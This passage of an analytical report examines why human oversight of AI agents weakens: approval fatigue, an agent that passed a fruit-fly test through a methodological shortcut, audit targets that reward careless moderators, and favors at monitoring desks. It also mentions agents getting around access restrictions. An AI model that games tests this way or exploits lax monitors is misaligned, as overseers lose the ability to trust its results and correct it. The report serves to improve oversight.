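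Many users had also stopped the approval questions from appearing. As of June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks fully off.

Users give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions. After about 750 sessions, according to the secondary summary jc-aiwiki, this share rose to over 40%, and the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks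 wrong, which would be a reasonable use of their attention. But an agent that doesn't ask can be stopped only by interrupting it, so interruptions would rise somewhat anyway. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, attributes the gradual increase in freedom to growing trust and adds that some users may also be adjusting the product to their taste.

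Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out how often people catch dangerous commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

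The testers missed a far larger share than radiologists do, though *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. Anthropic's numbers may also overstate the problem. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what for, and they may have seen the requests as an obstacle to finishing their task. The decline over the session might partly reflect who got that far, since people who click quickly reach 50 requests sooner. Finally, Anthropic published the study to support its decision to replace manual approval with its own automated check. Even so, if people really catch dangerous commands at several times the rate the testers did, they still approve most of them.

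A dedicated monitor's only job is to monitor, while a Claude Code user wants the agent to finish so they can move on. The results therefore apply more to companies that count their employees' approvals as human oversight than to companies with a staffed monitoring desk.

### When a 97% approval rate is correct

People may approve nearly everything because nearly everything deserves approval. Anthropic says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous request and no others would approve 99.9% of them.

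The approval rate by itself reveals almost nothing about safety. Suppose that two users each receive 10,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous:

| User | Dangerous requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 9 of 10 | 291 | 97% |
| Inattentive | 1 of 10 | 299 | 97% |

Both reject far more harmless requests than dangerous ones, perhaps because they would rather do the task another way. The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users read some of what the agent presents, but here too they may reject plans more often because they dislike them than because they consider them unsafe.

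Separating the two users requires data on individual decisions. The most direct method is to plant dangerous requests in people's normal work and count how many people refuse them. Anthropic ran this kind of test with its testers, not with people doing their normal work. Companies could also compare how long people spend on risky and routine requests, since an attentive reviewer should slow down for a command that deletes a database. They could check whether rejections are concentrated among the risky requests. To learn whether people review less carefully as they gain experience, companies would have to follow the same people over months while keeping the mix of requests similar. Otherwise, a rising approval rate might only mean that the agent had improved.

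Records of what went wrong would help too, and Anthropic has published some. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have had different tasks. An AI model graded the harm, and the figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs overall.

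On present evidence, both readings can be true. Most approvals are probably correct, and most users would probably also approve the rare request they should refuse.

### A correct answer from one fly

Approving a single command is easier than judging a finished piece of work. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology lab where scientists test AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly's data to represent all of them.

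That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the agent's results fell within the accepted range and it passed the test. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent reached its answer. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". On another group of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

A good record can mislead, because a reviewer who checks only results will count a run like this one as a success and have one more reason to trust the agent. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice. Their qualitative fieldwork doesn't measure this, but it fits the flight-simulator experiments.

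Checking how AI agents reached an answer takes much longer than checking the answer itself. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five agents worked together to identify the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour just to read them, which is longer than the 20 minutes per alert assumed in the queue examples. A reviewer under time pressure will be tempted to check only the answer, especially if the last fifty answers were right.

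### Signs that review is fading

A company could look for signs of weaker checking in its own records before anything goes wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest several signs in a paper that argues for a position and doesn't report new experiments. Each has a possible innocent explanation:

| What to track | Worrying pattern | Possible innocent explanation |
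|---|---|---|
| Review time | Falls while the approval rate stays the same, or doesn't rise for more complex work | The reviewer has become more skilled |
| Disagreement | The reviewer overrules the agent less often over time or on harder tasks | The agent has improved |
| Requests for evidence | The reviewer doesn't ask for more when the stakes rise | The alert already includes what they need |

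Review time is the easiest sign to measure and to misread. The English mammogram readers, for example, sped up during a session without a significant fall in cancer detection, so treating their speed as a warning would have raised a false alarm. A more telling sign is that a monitor spends the same time on every case, because careful readers need longer for complicated cases than for simple ones.

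Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking requests for evidence, but this still needs testing. They also recommend planting known errors, which would give more direct evidence than any of the patterns in the table.

Tracking monitors' review time and disagreements is workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge performance. Monitors who know that the company measures their review time can leave a case open while they do something else, and those who know that it counts disagreements can reject a few harmless cases. The measures are therefore most useful when they lead to a break or a change of task rather than a bad performance review.

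### Skills that fade without practice

Complacent reviewers who don't check the work may, after some years, lose the ability to do so. Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails. A software engineer who moves to a monitoring desk and stops programming might slowly lose the ability to tell a strange but sensible solution from a harmful one. Newer staff who have always worked with agents may never develop that ability.

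Research on pilots suggests which skills fade first. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft had held up fairly well, even among those who rarely practiced. They had more trouble tracking the plane's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognizing failed instruments. If reviewers of AI agents are similar, they will still be able to read code long after they have become worse at keeping track of a whole task and noticing that something doesn't fit, which are the abilities a monitor relies on most.

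The most relevant medical evidence is about colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The drop within months is worrying, but the study didn't assign doctors to use AI at random, so changes in patients or workload between the two periods may account for some of it.

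There is even less evidence about people who supervise AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of weaker critical thinking among AI users, developers' accounts of losing touch with their code, and an early experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. None of these measures whether reviewers become worse at catching an agent's mistakes over the years. Mitchell and colleagues also discuss the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorize, which demands more understanding. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much skill people will lose or for how long.

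The usual remedy is to have reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. If they spent half a day a week on this, it would take up 10% of their hours, and a seat that needs 5.2 people would need about 5.8. It is unknown whether half a day is enough, but testing reviewers once a year without AI would show whether their skills are holding up.

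## Quotas, quality scores and turnover in content moderation

An annual test can show whether reviewers have kept their skills, but managers usually also want to know how well they have worked recently. Facebook's contractors measured this by having an auditor re-judge a sample of each moderator's decisions. Moderators' jobs depended on the resulting score and, less formally, on how many posts they reviewed, and both gave them reasons to judge posts differently than they otherwise would have.

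### A shift in Phoenix

*The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) is one of the most detailed accounts of the job, though it is now a historical one. Newton interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor whose site in Phoenix, Arizona, had about 1,000 people moderating content for Facebook at $15 an hour.

A moderator whom Newton calls Miguel logged in at any free desk, clicked "resume reviewing" and received posts in no particular order. He spent less than 30 seconds on each and judged up to 400 a day. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, cite speeds of about 10 to 30 seconds per decision elsewhere. Miguel had no formal quota, but managers asked him to explain himself when his daily count fell into the 200s.

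For each post, Miguel had to decide whether it broke Facebook's rules and, if so, which one. The rules consisted of a public document, a longer internal one, and 15,000 words of commentary on difficult questions. Facebook usually changed them every other Wednesday and sent further guidance almost daily through a news feed that didn't show posts in date order. Six employees told Newton they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top of the feed.

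Each week, Facebook randomly picked 50 or 60 of Miguel's roughly 1,500 decisions for a second Cognizant employee to review. Facebook's own staff then checked some of these reviews. Facebook called the rate of agreement "accuracy" and set a target of 95%. The Phoenix site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s, and about 92% in February 2019. At Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, the target was 98%, and its 800 moderators regularly missed it, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay.

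Facebook instructed its contractors not to press moderators to meet quotas, according to a Washington Post article that HeraldNet republished. Moderators told the Post that having their accuracy constantly measured put them under just as much pressure.

### How the targets change a judgment

Miguel objected that "accuracy is only judged by agreement". If he and the auditor both let through an obvious sale of heroin, the decision counted as accurate. A moderator who knows how auditors tend to read a rule gains nothing by reading it more carefully than they do.

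The two-part decision also made removing a post riskier for a moderator's score than leaving it up, because a moderator who removed it also had to give the same reason as the auditor. Suppose a moderator sees a 60% chance that the auditor will say a post breaks the rules and, if so, a 60% chance of naming the same rule as the auditor. Removing the post then has a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) of earning the point, while leaving it up has a 40% chance, so the moderator scores better on average by leaving up a post that probably breaks the rules. The same could happen to human monitors of AI agents if they had to pick a category and a severity level for every escalation and auditors marked them on both.

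Time pressure also encourages quick answers. At 30 seconds per post, a moderator who spends five minutes on a difficult post could have reviewed ten ordinary ones in that time. Moderators could raise a hand and ask an expert on the floor, but this also took time. They could in principle send confusing questions to Facebook, but every moderator Newton asked said Cognizant's managers discouraged it, apparently for fear of annoying the client. Team leaders sometimes made up their own rules instead.

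Agreement is an even poorer measure when real problems are rare. In the million-run example, 9 of the 1,009 alerts were real. Suppose a monitor clears every alert without reading it, and an auditor who is always right re-judges 55 of them. About 60% of the time, the sample contains none of the real problems and the monitor scores 100%. About 99% of the time, the monitor scores above 95%. A monitor who misses every real problem would therefore almost always meet the accuracy target, and would work faster than one who reads the alerts.

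### Getting the point back

With 55 audited decisions, each mark is worth 1.8 percentage points. Two errors give a score of 96.4%, and three give 94.5%, which is below Facebook's target. Chance therefore matters a great deal from week to week:

| Long-run agreement with auditors | Weeks with a score below 95% |
|---|---|
| 99% | 2% |
| 97% | 23% |
| 95% | 52% |
| 92% | 83% |

Getting a single error reversed could bring a moderator's weekly quality score back up to target, so moderators had good reason to appeal every error. They called this "getting the point back". Cognizant later made appeals harder by requiring moderators to persuade one of the experts on the floor before an appeal could reach the auditor.

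Cognizant prohibited moderators from lobbying auditors directly, but two former auditors told Newton that it happened regularly. One of them, whom Newton calls Randy, sometimes found moderators waiting at his car after work. People tried to intimidate him into changing a mark five or six times in a year, and some threatened to beat him up. He began carrying a concealed gun to work and quit after about a year.

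Cognizant said it would investigate the safety problems. A Facebook spokeswoman said the stories didn't reflect most contractors' daily experience, and five moderators Newton met at the site told him, with their boss beside them, that they felt safe. Such threats may have been unusual, but disputes over scores were probably common. A report from New York University's Stern School of Business describes disputes with quality reviewers as a general problem in outsourced moderation that takes up time and attention and creates bad feeling at work.

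Successful appeals only raise moderators' quality scores, because moderators contest marks against them and nobody contests undeserved points. An appeal may succeed because the auditor was wrong, frightened or doing a friend a favor. Abolishing appeals would be unfair to moderators, since some correct real mistakes. Facebook's checks on its auditors could have caught some undeserved points, but only if the sample included decisions on which the moderator and auditor had agreed.

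### When careful reviewers disagree

A 95% target makes sense only if two careful people would nearly always reach the same answer. *Venire* (2024), which describes a system for sending contested cases to a panel, found only two studies that had tried to measure such agreement directly. Both used comments from large Reddit forums, where volunteers do most of the moderating. Moderators disagreed with one another on 23% of comments in one study and 13% in the other. They disagreed with the actual moderation decisions 26% to 28% of the time.

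Some agreement is luck. Two people who each approve most comments will often match even if neither reads them. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The study with 23% disagreement had a kappa of 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 57% of comments. The moderators' actual agreement, 77%, was a little under halfway between that level and 100%.

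Written rules reduce disagreement about which posts should stay up, but don't eliminate it. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), people judged Arabic posts about the Palestine-Israel conflict both by Facebook's written standards and by their own opinion of what should stay up. Agreement between them (kappa) was 0.52 with the standards and 0.37 without them.

The largest dataset is in *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. About one action in seven was part of a dispute, meaning a case in which moderators, human or automated, reversed one another. Disputes were relatively common over trolling, harassment and coordinated raids by other communities, where moderators have to guess at intent, and rare over spam and formatting. The true rate of disagreement may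 be higher, because a case counts as disputed only if a second moderator acted on it.

When one moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. It could also mean that senior moderators get to make the final decision, since the study treats the final action as correct, much as Facebook's contractors treated the auditor's decision.

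If reviewers agree on 99% of easy cases and 77% of hard ones, a team can reach 95% overall only if hard cases make up less than about 18% of its queue. A team that falls short may have careless members, a difficult queue or vague rules, and the score doesn't show which. Human monitors of AI agents will face similar cases, such as an agent that gets around an access restriction to finish a task that an employee did request. If two experienced monitors disagree on such a case, the sensible response is to clarify the instructions before marking either wrong.

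### Distress, and the people who left

Moderators also have to look at murders, sexual abuse and cruelty to animals. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. On a ten-question scale of psychological distress over the past week, 24% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, and 34% reached the level associated with clinical depression. An earlier online survey found higher shares, 35% and 48%, but its respondents were volunteers from an unknown population, and the most distressed may have been the most likely to respond. The newer figures are more reliable for that one company because most of its moderators took part.

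Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher, on a scale that runs to 40, than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The weekly and monthly group scored about the same as those who saw it less often. This suggests that daily exposure is the main danger, though a one-time survey can't rule out that distressed people notice or remember more of it. Of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support, half said their wellbeing had improved.

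*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) reported more reassuring results. It followed 311 moderators at the contractor TaskUs who had access to a resilience program during paid time. All the researchers worked for TaskUs. Symptoms of secondary trauma, which come from witnessing other people's suffering, stayed flat between the first months of the job and roughly the end of the first year. Burnout rose slightly but remained in the low range.

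However, only 131 of the 311 had data at the last of the three surveys. The rest had left, joined too late or not answered, and the researchers couldn't tell which. Based on the published averages, those who later dropped out of the data had an average burnout score of about 19.4 at the second survey, when everyone was still present, against 17.7 for those who remained. The final survey therefore covered a somewhat healthier group. The study also had no comparison group without the program, so it can't show that the program helped.

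Spence and DeMarco mention two legal cases over this harm. A Spanish court ruled that a moderator's work had caused their mental illness, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a case that accused it of failing to protect moderators from psychological injury.

### Burnout without disturbing images

Security analysts also burn out, though they rarely see anything gruesome. Sundaramurthy's team published the first major fieldwork on this in 2015, and *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too* (Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues, 2017) describes it again. An anthropologist trained five students with computer science backgrounds, who then took jobs in security centers. Over four years, the team studied two university centers and three corporate ones.

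The researchers found boredom where they had expected urgent investigations. Their first fieldworker burned out within weeks. He spent two to three hours a day matching records from different logs by hand, at about ten minutes per case. Analysts who wanted to investigate further often lacked permission to see the data they needed, and they were ultimately judged by how many cases they closed. Adam, a composite of several such analysts, closes the easy cases and escalates any that need real investigation.

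Adam escalates hard cases because that is the quickest way to get them off his desk, while Phoenix moderators avoided sending questions up to Facebook because it took time and annoyed their managers. Counting finished cases encourages people to do whatever takes the least effort, which isn't always clearing them.

Sundaramurthy and colleagues explain burnout as a cycle. Managers give little access or freedom to analysts whose skills they don't trust. Those analysts can then only follow the procedure, so they learn little and give managers no reason to trust them with more. Managers make this worse when they have to justify the center's budget with numbers and pay more attention to the numbers than to the work.

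At one center, researchers and analysts built a simple tool that gathered the basic facts of a case in ten seconds instead of ten minutes, which gave analysts time for more interesting work. The manager saw how easy the task had become and also assigned malware cases to an employee who normally checked regulatory compliance and wasn't comfortable with the task. The team had to redesign the tool before he could use it properly.

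This convincingly describes how burnout develops, but it doesn't measure how common burnout is or how many attacks burned-out analysts miss. In *Human Performance in Security Operations*, Thimmaraju, Rispens and Ahn found high burnout in 31% to 36% of respondents, but only 19 people responded, and 18 of them were heads of security. They also point out that no public dataset links analysts' wellbeing to their centers' performance.

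### What AI has left to people

Large platforms have since given much of this work to AI. In August 2025, TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. Elton reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026) that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. The other removals could number as many as 5.6 million, or about 62,000 a day, not counting videos that people reviewed and left up. Israel reports in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (2026) that TikTok and Meta laid off hundreds of people in Ireland and Spain as they turned to AI and moved part of the work elsewhere.

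Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years. It would also rely less on outside companies such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The headline is misleading because the 90% refers to work, not staff. Meta wanted AI to handle over 90% of the review workload for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

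People at Meta still handle complex decisions and appeals, according to OnMSFT. The aggregator Particle News gives two examples: reports to law enforcement and appeals from users whose accounts Meta has disabled. Fewer people are left to do this work. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian article from November in which an employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

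Employees also told the Guardian that the AI often misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removes posts it shouldn't. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both claims can be true. Suppose people make 45 mistakes on 900 easy cases and 20 on 100 hard ones, while AI makes 27 and 30. The AI makes 12% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more on the hard cases. Meta's statement doesn't explain how the company decided what counts as a mistake, which matters most where reviewers disagree.

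Alipour and colleagues tested six language models on their Reddit cases. The best model did little better than guessing on comments that human moderators had disagreed about, and somewhat better on undisputed ones. The models were small or older and saw only the comment and the community's rules, so the result is better evidence of which cases are hard than of what AI could do by late 2026.

Once AI takes over the easy cases, the old targets for speed and agreement no longer make sense, and a manager who kept them would wrongly conclude that the team had become slow and careless. Suppose a team has 820 easy cases, which take 15 seconds each and on which reviewers agree 99% of the time, and 180 hard ones, which take two minutes each and on which they agree 77% of the time. The team averages 34 seconds per case and 95% agreement. With only the hard cases left, the averages become two minutes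 and 77%, even though everyone works exactly as before.

### Turnover on a monitoring desk

Trauma from violent images shouldn't affect people who read the logs of coding agents, though it could affect those who review chatbot conversations or test models for harmful output. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, which applies research on moderators to people who test AI systems, cites a survey in which moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used their employer's mental health services were not. Facebook's moderators had signed agreements not to discuss their work even with their families. Monitors who read confidential transcripts may have to sign similar agreements, and those working night shifts alone would then have nobody to talk to about their work.

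Boredom, lack of authority and crude targets can drive people out even when the content isn't disturbing. Most of the former moderators Newton interviewed had quit after about a year, whereas Crowley found that 3 to 5 years was typical in security centers. If monitors stayed a year on average and each replacement took six months to hire and train, every position would be empty for 6 months out of 18. A seat that needs 5.2 people would be short by about 1.7 on average, or a third of its staff. Cognizant could tolerate high turnover because its training took about four weeks. If replacements were ready in a month, the same seat would be short by only 0.4 of a person, but monitors probably need more than a month to learn what a company's agents normally do.

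## Favors, leniency and workarounds

When a monitoring desk is short of a third of its staff, the remaining monitors still have to cover every hour, and they often decide among themselves how to do it. One monitor might watch two queues while a colleague sleeps. This is an informal favor, an unrecorded concession between colleagues or between a monitor and the people whose work the monitor checks, usually with something expected in return. A workaround is an unofficial way of getting work done by bypassing a rule or safeguard.

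Monitors have many chances to do favors because they decide which cases matter. They depend on colleagues to cover their breaks and on other teams to explain odd cases, and they rarely have time to follow every rule and still clear the queue. Since real problems are rare, a small concession almost never has a bad result, so monitors come to believe from experience that concessions are safe.

### The night shift in Zurich

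Late on July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. Air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's federal air accident investigation bureau (BFU), describes an arrangement among the Zurich controllers that managers had tolerated for years. Two controllers worked each night, and when traffic thinned out, one went to a lounge to rest and usually did not return until morning.

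The arrangement began when three controllers worked at night. Two stayed at their screens while the third took a break, which unofficially became longer at quiet times. Staff shortages later cut the shift to two, but controllers kept taking the long break, which left one person in charge of the center's entire airspace. The center had no written procedure for this and hadn't considered the risks.

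On the night of the accident, technicians were also changing how the center's computers divided up the airspace, and several safeguards disappeared within minutes:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 11:00 p.m. | The supervisor goes off duty and leaves some of his tasks to the controllers |
| 11:10 | Technicians start work in the control room |
| 11:13 | The radar display switches to a backup mode |
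| About 11:15 | One controller leaves to rest |
| 11:18 | The display can no longer show a warning when two aircraft are on course to come too close |
| After 11:23 | The direct phone lines to neighboring centers stop working |
| 11:33 | Controllers in Karlsruhe see the conflict and begin 11 failed attempts to phone Zurich |
| 11:35 | The aircraft collide |

The remaining controller was also guiding a delayed Airbus to a regional airport. Neither controller had known about this flight when the other one left. It required a second workstation with its own radio frequency, so he had to move between two screens set to different scales. By the time he told the Russian crew to descend, he could no longer ensure a safe distance between the two aircraft.

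The colleague's absence was only part of the explanation. Investigators identified two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Russian crew followed his instruction after an onboard warning to climb. Had the radar display's warning been available, it would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision and given even a lone controller ample time. The favor had worked for years partly because such safeguards were available.

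The controller could have asked his colleague for help, but the lounge was out of earshot and he would have had to phone. The BFU considered it likely that a controller in his position would face a "psychological barrier" to interrupting a colleague's rest. Asking for help would have meant taking back the favor. A technical expert stood near the workstation, ready to help, but nobody had explained his role to the controller, who took him for another technician. The controllers' assistants said they avoided judging how the work was going because some controllers saw that as overstepping.

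The center had written rules for controllers who worked alone during the day. A supervisor had to check the traffic load frequently, and a colleague had to be able to step in quickly. Swiss authorities were concerned even about this daytime arrangement, after two incidents in which aircraft came too close to each other. At night there was no supervisor and the only colleague was in the lounge, but the center didn't count the night shift as working alone, so it never applied the rules.

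A similar favor on an AI monitoring desk wouldn't show up in the roster, which would still list two reviewers on duty. If one of them slept while 2.7 cases an hour arrived, the average wait would start to climb from 5 minutes toward 3 hours, but it wouldn't get that far in one night.

### Sleeping operators and guards at Peach Bottom

In March 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), control room staff periodically slept or neglected their duties for at least five months, particularly on the shift from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. Managers either knew and condoned this or should have known. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company (PECo)* (Stello, 1988) adds that operators played video games and sometimes left the control room area unattended.

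The NRC proposed to fine the company $1.25 million and said it would fine 33 present or former operators $500 to $1,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The NRC had never before imposed civil penalties on individual operators. Shift supervisors also slept, so an operator reporting a sleeping colleague might have had to report the boss as well.

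Twenty years later, the plant's guards had a similar problem. In March 2007, a former security manager wrote to the NRC that guards were covering for each other so that they could nap for 10 minutes or more. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, which later examined how the agency had handled the letter, the manager wrote that guards woke up for their supervisors' radio checks and then went back to sleep. The manager also wrote that some guards had to wake others for the checks and felt that this made them part of a cover-up.

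The letter didn't prove any of this, but a guard was already filming colleagues. The videos, taken on four days between March and August, showed ten guards who appeared inattentive in the "ready room", where they waited between patrols in case of an attack. All ten belonged to the same team. After a television station obtained the videos in September, an NRC inspection team (2007) concluded that inattentiveness in the room had become acceptable on that team. The room was dim, noisy and badly ventilated. Supervisors couldn't check it unannounced because the door was locked and a file cabinet blocked the only window.

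Long hours don't seem to have been the main cause. None of the ten guards had worked more than 57 hours that week, well under the 72-hour limit, so a manager who checked only work-hour records would have found nothing wrong. The guards were also inattentive at all times of day and at different points in their shifts.

Interviews and an unannounced visit also failed to detect the sleeping guards. The NRC team interviewed seven of the ten guards in the videos, and all seven denied that they had been inattentive or had seen anyone else who was. The plant's owner, Exelon, had also interviewed guards that spring and found no evidence for the letter's claims. When NRC inspectors arrived unannounced at 3 a.m. on September 11, every guard they saw appeared attentive and nobody reported a problem. However, the agency had told Exelon about the videos the day before, so the plant may have expected a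 visit.

The inspectors concluded that the plant's security was not significantly degraded, because the guards in the ready room weren't responsible for detecting intruders, carried two communication devices each, and had completed their patrols. A monitor who sleeps while an agent is running would leave a more serious gap, since detection is the monitor's job.

### How prison guards lose authority

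The favors in Zurich and at Peach Bottom were between colleagues, but monitors can also go easy on the people they watch. A classic account is Sykes (1956), *La corrupción de la autoridad y la rehabilitación*, the Spanish translation of an article about an American maximum security prison with about 1,100 inmates. Guards there often failed to report broken rules, passed on forbidden information and neglected basic security, but seldom because they were bribed. Sykes attributes their loss of authority to friendship, reciprocity and the gradual handover of their duties.

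Friendship develops because the guard spends the whole shift among the prisoners and can't easily keep his distance. Like anyone, he is under social pressure to be nice, and prisoners ridicule him if he isn't. He also resents some of his superiors' orders, and the prisoners sympathize because they too feel subject to arbitrary decisions.

Reciprocity has more to do with how the prison judges its guards. Superiors see a noisy, dirty cell block as a sign that the guard can't handle prisoners, and this affects his pay and promotion. He can't force hundreds of men to cooperate, and if he keeps calling for help or handing out punishments, he becomes a burden on an administration that is always short of staff. He has few rewards to offer, so one of the best ways he can get cooperation is to overlook small offenses or stay away from places where he would discover them. He may also want the prisoners'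 goodwill in case they ever take him hostage in a riot.

Guards hand over their duties through small conveniences, none of which looks like a decision to give up control. A prisoner the guard trusts starts to help with reports, cell checks or locking and unlocking doors, and eventually does much of the guard's work.

A guard who has lost his authority has trouble regaining it. If he tries to become stricter, prisoners may threaten to send his superiors an anonymous note about what he used to allow. A new guard who takes over a lax cell block faces prisoners who regard the existing arrangement as their right. Punishment also loses its moral force, because prisoners see it as a personal attack by someone who used to overlook violations.

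No one knows how common this was, as Sykes acknowledged. In the 1980s another researcher, Lombardo, disputed Sykes's account with statistics from a New York prison. Glaser and Fry (1987) considered those statistics unsuitable for testing the account. Their research in three California prisons supported Sykes, including on the roles of reciprocity and of duties lost by default. The mechanisms are therefore better established than their frequency, and all the evidence comes from American prisons of several decades ago.

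### Safeguards that are a nuisance

People are most likely to bypass a safeguard that takes effort every day and rarely seems to help. The radio checks at Peach Bottom are an example. Supervisors called each post in a predictable order, every 15 minutes on evening and night shifts and every 30 minutes during the day. If the former manager's letter was right, guards could sleep between calls and a colleague could wake anyone who didn't hear the radio, so the check showed only that somebody in the room was awake.

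Exelon began calling the posts in random order at the inspectors' suggestion. If calls are spread evenly over each 15-minute round, a fixed order gives a guard who has just answered 15 minutes before the next call, while a random order brings the next call within 10 minutes about 22% of the time. This makes a 10-minute nap riskier, but a willing colleague can still wake the sleeper.

Workarounds can also be open. Claude Code users who wrote broad approval rules were using a feature of the product, and security teams usually add exclusions as part of their job. Unlike a favor that depends on a colleague's silence, these workarounds leave a record, so someone can later review and reverse them.

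Even official exceptions can go unrecorded. Zurich's center had an audible warning for aircraft that came too close to each other. The center switched it off during the day and back on for each night shift. The system didn't log these changes, so the only evidence was a check mark on a daily list. On the night of the accident, the computer issued the warning 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room heard it. Later technical checks found no malfunction.

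### When bending the rules helps

A monitor who never does favors isn't necessarily a better monitor. Most of the offenses that prison guards overlook are minor, and Sykes notes that the administration itself relies on some voluntary cooperation from prisoners. Unions have long protested through "work to rule", in which employees follow every rule to the letter, because it slows everything down. *Crime and Punishment in the Factory* (Bensman and Gerver, 1963) discusses the role of rule-breaking in maintaining a factory's social system.

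The Zurich arrangement also had some merit, because controllers normally worked two nights in a row, and even short naps on night shifts have improved controllers' reaction times. A center could plan similar naps but keep enough people on duty to cover them, and it could cancel the nap on a night when technicians were taking the radar and phones out of service.

If monitors regularly skip a step, the step may be useless, or the desk may have too few people to carry it out. A manager who punishes every shortcut will hear about fewer of them, but people won't necessarily take fewer. The most worrying shortcuts remove a safeguard while the records show it as present, because other people then rely on it.

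### The monitor's colleagues own the agents

Monitors of AI agents would most likely be lenient toward the agents' owners, the employees who set the agents to work and need the results. Owners work for the same company as the monitors and may eat lunch with them. What follows is inferred from older jobs, and researchers have not observed it on an AI monitoring desk.

An alert often makes sense only to someone who knows what the agent was supposed to do, and the quickest way to find out is to ask its owner. An owner who always answers promptly and politely makes the monitor's job easier, and after a few months the monitor may start to clear that owner's alerts with a brief question, or none. Stopping a run may make a colleague miss a deadline and bring a complaint to the monitor's manager. If managers judge the desk partly by how few complaints it causes, monitors have a reason to be lenient,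 much like prison guards whose superiors want a quiet cell block.

Duties could also drift from monitors to owners. Owners might begin by explaining their alerts, then draft the notes that close them, and finally suggest which kinds of alert the desk should stop raising. Each step saves time and may be sensible, since the owner knows the work best. But the owner also has the strongest reason to want the run to continue, and by the end the monitor is mostly approving the owner's decisions.

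This kind of leniency would be hard to see in the figures. Suppose monitors in the million-run example clear 3 in 10 alerts on the owner's word, and real problems are as common among these as among the rest. The monitors would miss about 3 of the 9 real problems that reach them, but the share of real problems among the alerts they read would stay the same. The queue would also be shorter and the owners happier.

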